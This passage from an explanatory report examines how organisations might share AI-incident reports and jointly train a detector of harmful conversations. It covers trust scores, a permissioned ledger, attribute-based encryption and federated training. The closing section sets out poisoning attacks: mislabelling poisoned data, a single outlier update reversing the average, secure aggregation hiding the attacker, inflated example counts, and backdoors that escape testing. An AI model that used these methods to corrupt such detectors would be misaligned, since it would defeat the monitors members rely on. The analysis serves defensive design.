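D is one member's direct experience of another, such as how often past exchanges succeeded. I is other members' feedback, weighted toward recent feedback and trustworthy members. α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to direct experience. In Ali and colleagues' example, D is 0.75, I is 0.60 and α is 0.7, which gives a score of 0.705.

A patient attacker can earn a good score and then misuse it. If it sends 19 true reports and then a false one, 95 per cent of its reports are still true. Scores are also unreliable when members send only a report or two a year, as they might in an AI network. And a score needs a lasting identity, so a firm's reports accumulate even under a pseudonym, and each gives readers another clue to which firm sent them.

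TrustShare records reports on a *permissioned ledger*, a shared record that only approved organisations can read and extend. The sender encrypts its report, stores it on a distributed file network and enters the file's hash in the ledger. Members' computers check the entry before accepting it, and after that nobody can replace the report unnoticed.

*Attribute-based encryption* lets the sender build a condition into the encrypted report, so that only members whose keys have the right attributes can decrypt it. In one of Ali and colleagues' examples, the reader must be an analyst at a certified laboratory in the United States with a particular clearance, and the key expires after 48 hours. A member who has already decrypted the report can still keep it after the key expires. In the refund case, the condition could be that the reader has bought the dataset, but someone would first have to issue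 that attribute to the right firms, and only the supplier knows all of them.

TrustShare would not hide the fine-tuning firm from recipients, because the sender's verified identity accompanies the file's hash. The paper lists *ring signatures* as an option, which prove that somebody in a group signed a message without revealing who. But the scheme it describes hides the members that approve ledger entries, not the report's author.

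In laboratory tests, the best configuration handled 500 transactions a second, far more than an AI network needs, with a delay of 75 milliseconds. As of June 2025, field trials were still only planned. A ledger is probably worth the extra complexity only if members can't agree on a centre to keep the records.

### Poisoning a shared detector

Members that train a detector together share model updates instead of reports, so nobody reads what each member contributes. A malicious member could label poisoned conversations as clean and train the shared detector to miss them.

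Shafee and colleagues measured a similar effect in a single classifier that its owner kept retraining. Over seven rounds, they added 9,402 fake texts, labelled as genuine security news, to its training data. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed texts and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.93 after the first round to 0.57 after the last. It was still above 0.90 after 4,500 fakes, so the owner might not have noticed the attack until it was well advanced. But the attack required many fakes. By the end, they made up nearly half of the texts labelled as security news.

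In joint training, a member can do damage faster by sending a false update. Suppose five members, the number in Camalan and Celiktas's prototype, each propose a change to one of the detector's weights. Four honest members propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker proposes −20. The average is −3.16, so the attacker alone has reversed the direction of the change. A coordinator that sees all five numbers can use the median, 1.0, instead and ask the member that sent −20 for an explanation.

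*Secure aggregation* prevents this check. Each pair of members agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel out when the coordinator adds up the updates, so it learns only the total, −15.8. This protects honest members' data, but the coordinator can't calculate the median or tell who sent −20.

Camalan and Celiktas simulate secure aggregation and limit the size of each member's update. If the limit is 1 in this example, the honest members send 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, the attacker can send nothing below −1, and the average is at least 0.58. The detector then learns more slowly but in the right direction. But with secure aggregation, each member's software has to apply the limit, and the coordinator can't see whether it did. Members could attach a zero-knowledge proof that their updates are within the limit, but a small, carefully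 chosen poisoned update would still pass.

The attacker may also be able to gain influence by overstating how many training examples it has, because the averaging formula that Camalan and Celiktas use gives more weight to members with more examples. If four other members have 1,000 examples each and the attacker claims 10,000, the attacker gets 71 per cent of the weight unless somebody checks the claim.

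The coordinator can still test the combined detector on verified examples before releasing it, without access to anyone's update. The test should reveal a general decline like the one in Shafee and colleagues' experiment, but it would miss a backdoor unless the examples happened to contain the trigger. Because only a handful of AI incidents are known, members would probably do better to share verified examples, which others can inspect, than to train a detector together.
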